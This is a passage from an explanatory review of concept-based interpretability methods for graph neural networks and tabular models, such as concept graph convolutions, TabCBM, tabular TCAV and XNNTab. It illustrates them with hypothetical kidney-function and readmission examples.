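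The design helped most on Grid-House, an artificial dataset in which the network must recognise graphs that contain a grid or a house but not both. Its accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 80.4% for a version of the earlier concept network that used average pooling. GIP, a method based on prototypes, reached 100%. On Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary, the new network was less than two percentage points more accurate than the older one.

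The subgraph concepts alone explain less than these accuracies suggest. On House-Colour, where the network classifies graphs by the colour of the houses in them, a decision tree given all the subgraph concepts was right 50.4% of the time, compared with 98.3% when it was also given the scores.

The scores are also hard to interpret. Magister and colleagues call them importance scores, but note that nothing in the training makes a high score mean "important". In one Grid-House example, the network put the grid and the house into the same subgraph, which scored 0.76, only slightly above the base graph's subgraphs, which scored between 0.55 and 0.74. The user still had to separate the two motifs in the drawing.

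### Concepts at every round of message passing

The concept encoder module forms concepts only after the last round of message passing, so users can see a node's final concept but not how it formed. In *Concept Graph Convolutions*, also from 2026, Magister and Liò apply the same softmax and division after every round. Each node then has a concept at each stage, which the network can pass to neighbouring nodes. The standard version mixes these concepts with ordinary embeddings, while a "pure" version passes on only the concepts.

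The networks remained accurate. On BA-Shapes, the standard version reached 98.9% and the pure version 98.7%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary graph network. On most of the artificial node datasets, completeness rose from round to round, as information from further away reached each node.

The layer also learns how to weight a node's neighbours. It combines two kinds of weight, one from the links in the graph and another, called attention, from comparing the node's concepts with each neighbour's. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets the balance, and a training penalty pulls it towards 0.8, in favour of concepts. In the standard version, γ still stayed below 0.4 in most layers on four of the five node datasets. This makes sense because these tasks depend mainly on structure, but it limits how much the attention weights can explain.

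In one worked example, for a bottom node of a house in BA-Shapes, the pure network gave attention weights of 0.48 and 0.34 to two neighbours in the house and 0.18 to a neighbour in the base graph. All three neighbours had the same concept at that stage, although one wasn't in a house, and γ was only 0.10, so the weights are a less sensible explanation than they appear. Magister and Liò advise caution in reading them. They also warn that repeated rescaling could lose information, though they saw no sign of this in their experiments.

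### Chemists and clinicians

Jamnik is not an author of either 2026 paper, and neither reports a study with people. She co-wrote an earlier paper, *GCI* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2023), which presents a way to measure how well a discovered concept agrees with a proposed human interpretation. Kazhdan and colleagues applied it to GNNs that predict properties of molecules. Their proposed interpretations were functional groups, the small groups of atoms that chemists use to describe how a molecule behaves. They report a completeness of 0.76 for these interpretations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

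This is a stricter test than looking at five drawings, because it can show that a proposed meaning fits badly. It also uses chemists' existing vocabulary in the evaluation. But somebody has to propose the meaning first, so the method helps little with a rare cluster that nobody recognises.

Another approach is to build a hierarchy of concepts. *Everybody Needs a Little HELP* (2023), which Magister co-wrote, groups connected nodes in several stages and reports concepts that are more precise and less noisy than those from earlier methods. The evidence comes from results on a new metric and the authors' own inspection of the concepts.

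In *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks*, Farace di Villaforesta, Magister and colleagues (2023) turned stained slides of breast tissue into graphs and trained a GNN to predict cancer from them. They combined GCExplainer with Logic Explained Networks to explain the GNN. They describe the results as promising for clinicians, but report no evaluation by clinicians in the abstract.

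## Concepts as functions of columns in a table

A person can try to name a concept in a graph by looking at drawings of the nodes that share it. Tables have no equivalent drawings, so Zarlenga and colleagues first had to define what a concept in a table could be. According to *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024), they defined it as a nonlinear function of a subset of correlated features. They built Tabular Concept Bottleneck Models (TabCBM) on this definition.

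In symbols, the value of concept *j* for a row *x* is

*c*ⱼ = *g*ⱼ(*x*[*S*ⱼ]),

where *S*ⱼ is a set of columns, *x*[*S*ⱼ] is the row's values in those columns, and *g*ⱼ is a function of them.

Grouping columns can make an explanation much shorter. A generalized additive model, a common interpretable model for tables, learns a separate function for each column and adds up the results, so a reader would have 200 curves to study for a table with 200 columns. *CAT* (2024), which also groups columns into concepts, points out that people find such explanations harder to interpret as the number of features grows.

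### Kidney function, and a concept without a name

Suppose that a hospital's table has columns for creatinine, urea and cystatin C, three substances that the kidneys filter out of the blood. When the kidneys fail, all three levels tend to rise together, so the columns are correlated. Divide each measurement by the upper limit of its normal range and call the average of the three results *m*. One possible concept is then

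*c* = 1 / (1 + exp(−4(*m* − 1))),

which is close to 0 for healthy kidneys and close to 1 for failing ones.

| Patient | Creatinine | Urea | Cystatin C | *m* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing kidneys | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.92 |
| Healthy but very muscular | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| Healthy | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.17 |

Muscle produces creatinine, so the second patient has a high level for a harmless reason, and the other two columns keep the concept below 0.5. The function is also nonlinear. Adding 0.4 to every measurement raises *c* by 0.33 for the healthy patient but by only 0.07 for the one with failing kidneys, whose *c* is already near the maximum. A doctor could easily call this concept "poor kidney function".

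Suppose the same hospital wants to predict which patients will be back within a month. A model learns a function of sodium level, platelet count and the hour of the blood test that predicts this well, and the three columns are correlated. This function fits the definition of a concept just as well as kidney function does, but doctors have no word for it. It might reflect an illness that nobody has described, staff ordering night-time tests mainly for patients they are worried about, or a quirk of one year's data.

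The definition therefore specifies the form of a concept but doesn't require that people recognise it. The slides for the NeSy Summer School's *Foundations of Interpretable AI* (2025) count every function as interpretable, but note that not every function is easy for every user to interpret. On that view, the readmission function is a concept that is hard to interpret, but if people must be able to recognise a concept, the function is only a candidate.

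This may be why the University of Cambridge lectures still called concepts in tables "ill-defined". According to the course page, the lecturers were Jamnik, Espinosa Zarlenga and Shams, three of the TabCBM paper's five authors. The slide doesn't explain the remark, but the formal definition is broad enough to admit both kidney function and the readmission function, so it leaves much of what counts as a concept unsettled.

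The word "correlated" is also a problem, because two columns can be correlated for trivial reasons, such as one recording weight in kilograms and the other in pounds. An experiment from 2022 shows that some useful combinations involve columns that are not correlated at all.

### Concepts that the user writes down

That experiment comes from *Concept-Based Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pendyala and Choi, 2022), which extends TCAV to tables. Its concepts are true-or-false conditions on columns, such as "age < 25". TCAV needs examples with and without the concept, and a program can separate the rows of a table into these two groups by checking the condition. The rest of the method, including the linear classifier that finds the concept's direction, works as it does for images. The experiment used TabNet, a network designed for tables that selects a few columns to use at each of several decision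 steps.

If there are too few real rows, Pendyala and Choi generate more with CTGAN, a model that learns to produce artificial rows resembling the real ones. They train it on the whole table and keep sampling until they have enough rows on each side of the condition. The positive examples then approximate the distribution

P(*r* | age < 25),

which is the distribution of real rows *r* for people under 25. Filling in each column at random would ignore the links between columns and produce, say, many 19-year-olds with doctorates.

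Pendyala and Choi's first test used an artificial table with a million training rows. The label is 1 when the first two columns, X1 and X2, have opposite signs and 0 when they have the same sign, so neither column alone helps predict the label. They averaged the directional derivatives instead of counting the positive ones, which allows negative scores. For class 1, the two opposite-sign concepts, such as "X1 > 0 and X2 < 0", had positive scores and the two same-sign concepts had negative ones. For class 0, the signs of the scores were reversed. Conditions on two irrelevant columns produced classifiers no better than guessing, and a statistical test removed those conditions.

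The columns of this table are independent, so TabCBM's definition, read literally, would exclude the concept "X1 and X2 have opposite signs", even though that concept alone determines the label. Correlation is a sensible clue that several columns measure one underlying thing, as with the kidneys, but requiring it seems too restrictive.

The second test used the Adult Income data, in which the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The five concepts were being under 25, coming from Mexico, being female, coming from India and having a doctorate. In the training data, the share of people with low incomes falls across these groups in that order, and the TCAV scores followed the same trend. Scores based on CTGAN's rows agreed with those based on real rows. Filling columns at random gave unreliable classifiers, although it had worked almost as well as the original data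 on the artificial table, which has no links between columns to lose.

Pendyala and Choi take the matching trend as evidence that TCAV reveals biases in the training data. The match is reassuring, but a ranking of five groups is a small test, and counting rows would have given the same ranking. The method is more useful for locating a suspected bias within a network. Pendyala and Choi propose calling a classifier fair if its scores for "female" and "not female" are equal. By comparing these scores at each decision step, a user can see which steps contribute to a biased prediction.

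Users write the conditions themselves, so they know what each concept means from the start, but they can only test ideas they already have. A doctor could write "creatinine, urea and cystatin C all above normal", but nobody would think to write down the readmission function. Several concepts in the income test also stay close to the raw inputs, such as "female", which is a value in one column.

In TabCBM, the model proposes the concepts instead of the user. Zarlenga and colleagues' claim to have given the first definition of a tabular concept is true only in a fairly narrow sense. Pendyala and Choi preceded them, and so did *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020), which proposed a way to learn "transparent concept definitions" for tables with many columns. That method relies on user feedback, for example about which concepts are similar.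 TabCBM's definition is more general because it also covers concepts that no user has proposed or commented on.

### What TabCBM learned to recover

TabCBM is explainable by design, and it can be trained with labels for some concepts or with none. In the kidney example, a hospital might have a specialist's assessment for some patients, and those labels would tie one concept to kidney function from the start. Without labels, someone has to work out what each concept means after training. The workshop version by Zarlenga and colleagues focuses on training without concept labels and gives medicine and genomics as the motivation.

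Across artificial and real tables, Zarlenga and colleagues found that TabCBM performed better than or competitively with state-of-the-art methods. So a model for tables can make predictions through concepts without losing much accuracy, as the bottleneck models for images can. But we can learn little about the concepts themselves from this result, since the readmission function could improve accuracy as much as kidney function does.

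The team measured interpretability by how well the model discovered concepts that were already known. They could do this with artificial data because researchers choose which concepts generate the labels. Some of these datasets imitated single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is in individual cells. In a table of such data, each row is a cell and each column is a gene. There can be thousands of columns, and genes that the cell regulates together have correlated activity, so the data suit TabCBM's definition of a concept. Zarlenga and colleagues report that the model discovered important concepts in these artificial datasets.

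This is stronger evidence than a researcher's opinion of a drawing, because the answer was fixed before training. It shows that TabCBM can find a real combination of columns without being told which ones to combine. However, a planted concept is one that somebody has already written down as a function. Real cells have no such predefined concepts, so a biologist looking at a discovered group of genes would have to decide whether it was a known process, a new one or an artefact of how the laboratory prepared the sample.

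The same difficulty affects interventions, in which an expert identifies and corrects mispredicted concepts. The team found that these can improve TabCBM's performance. For example, dialysis removes creatinine and urea from the blood, so a patient tested just after a session may look healthier than they are. A doctor who knows about the dialysis could raise the value for "poor kidney function" and let the model predict again. But the doctor first has to know that the concept is kidney function. Even an expert could find the right value of the readmission function for a given patient only by calculating it from the same three columns.

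### Many concepts fit the same data

Even when a table contains concepts a doctor would recognise, a model trained only on task labels may learn different ones. Suppose a patient's risk is *k* + *i*, where *k* stands for poor kidney function and *i* for inflammation. A model could learn *k* and *i* and add them. It could also learn *a* = *k* + *i* and *b* = *k* − *i*, and predict the risk from *a* alone.

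| Patient | *k* | *i* | *a* = *k* + *i* | *b* = *k* − *i* | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly kidney trouble | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Mainly inflammation | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

Both models make the same predictions for every possible patient, so no amount of data on risk can show which pair of concepts is right. This identifiability problem matters to the user because a doctor can assess *k* and *i*, while *b* has no obvious meaning and correcting it would never change a prediction.

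Limiting each concept to a small set of columns helps. Computing *a* takes the columns for both kidney function and inflammation, so a model trained to favor small sets would be more likely to learn *k* and *i*. This doesn't completely solve the problem, because a model could still learn 1 − *k* or *k*² in place of *k*. And if creatinine and cystatin C almost always rise together, a concept based on either one fits the data nearly as well as a concept based on both. The more strongly the columns are correlated, the harder it is to tell from the data which of them belong to the concept.

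Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, set out conditions under which a method can provably find the right concepts. They assume that hidden causal variables *G* generate the data through

*X* = *f*(*G*) + ε,

where *f* is a function that one could in principle undo and ε is noise. They also assume that the concepts people care about correspond to these hidden variables. Under further assumptions, existing methods can recover the variables from unlabelled data, but only in an unknown order and after an unknown transformation of each one. In the example, the method might return 1 − *i* first and *k*² second.

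A person then has to supply labels to match the learned variables to the concepts. For each concept *i*, Fokkema and colleagues choose weights β that minimise

(1/*n*) ‖*C*ᵢ − Φβ‖² + λ√*p* Σⱼ ‖βʲ‖.

Here *C*ᵢ contains the concept's labels for *n* examples. Φ contains the learned variables, each expanded into *p* numbers so that the match can be nonlinear, and βʲ is the group of weights on variable *j*. The first term measures how badly the weighted variables fit the labels. The second pushes whole groups of weights to zero, so that ideally only one variable remains, which is the concept's match.

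Their theorem guarantees the correct match with high probability if there are enough labels and the variables are not too strongly correlated. In the simplest case, where each concept is a rescaled variable, every correlation has to be below 1/14, or about 0.07. With ten concepts, label noise a tenth as large as a concept's spread, and correlations of at most 1/28, the theorem requires about 2,200 labelled examples to guarantee all ten matches with 90% probability. The method works better than this suggests, since Fokkema and colleagues report good results with few labels on artificial data and images. But the correlation limit would be hard to meet with hospital data, where kidney function, age and blood pressure are all related.

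The result doesn't apply directly to TabCBM, which learns its concepts differently. But it shows how much a method has to assume to guarantee the right concepts, and that even then it needs some labels to tell which is which. TabCBM's option of using partial labels is therefore more important than it may seem. Artificial tables can be built to satisfy such assumptions, but nobody can check whether the hidden variables in a real table match what doctors have names for.

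Even with labels, a learned concept can also carry information unrelated to its intended meaning, a problem Fokkema and colleagues describe as concept leakage. In their example, a model trained on photos from Switzerland learns to associate "cow" with mountains, then fails on photos of cows in flat fields. The University of Cambridge lectures list leakage as an open problem and cite *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which Jamnik co-wrote.

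Researchers therefore need good ways to measure whether a model has learned the right concepts. Jamnik's *Publications* (2025) lists a paper on this, *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023), written with Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and four others. When a model discovers concepts without labels, a fair score must not depend on their order or scale. Otherwise, a model would score badly for returning 1 − *k* where the researchers had planted *k*. A high score then means that the information is present, but a user still has to notice that the scale is reversed.

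### Attaching names afterwards

Several newer methods for tables try to make concepts easier to name. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) starts from concepts that people already understand and searches for neurons that respond to them, scoring how strongly and how selectively each neuron responds. Knauer and colleagues used it to find interpretable neurons in TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tables. Like TCAV, it avoids the naming problem by starting with named concepts, so it can't reveal a concept that nobody has thought of.

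*InterpreTabNet*, a 2024 variant of TabNet, instead trains the network to select small, distinct sets of columns and then has GPT-4 describe each selection in words. This is convenient, but GPT-4 could probably write a plausible sentence about the readmission function too. Post-hoc explanations are also prone to confirmation bias, according to the University of Cambridge lectures. A doctor who sees creatinine and urea in a list of columns, for example, may say "kidney function" without checking how the function combines them.

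XNNTab goes further and makes the named parts the basis of the prediction. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTab*, first train a neural network on the table, which gives each row a list of activations *h*. A sparse autoencoder then rewrites that list using a dictionary of features. In its usual form, it computes feature values *z* and minimises

‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ Σⱼ |*z*ⱼ|,

where the columns of *D* are the dictionary entries. The first term keeps the rewritten version close to the original, and the second keeps most feature values at zero. The hope is that each remaining feature is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to only one thing.

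An automated method then gives each feature a readable meaning, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the features. A user could see, for instance, that "high creatinine in an older patient" added 0.3 to the score and "normal blood pressure" subtracted 0.1. Elhadri and colleagues report that XNNTab outperforms interpretable models and is about as accurate as comparable black-box networks. An earlier paper on the model, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), reports that it performs as well as or better than the best black-box networks.

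The model finds the concepts in both XNNTab and TabCBM, but XNNTab has an explicit step for naming them, so users don't have to interpret a function of several columns themselves. The naming step needs a separate test, because predictions depend on the feature values, not their names. If the automated method swapped the names of two features, XNNTab's accuracy would not change.
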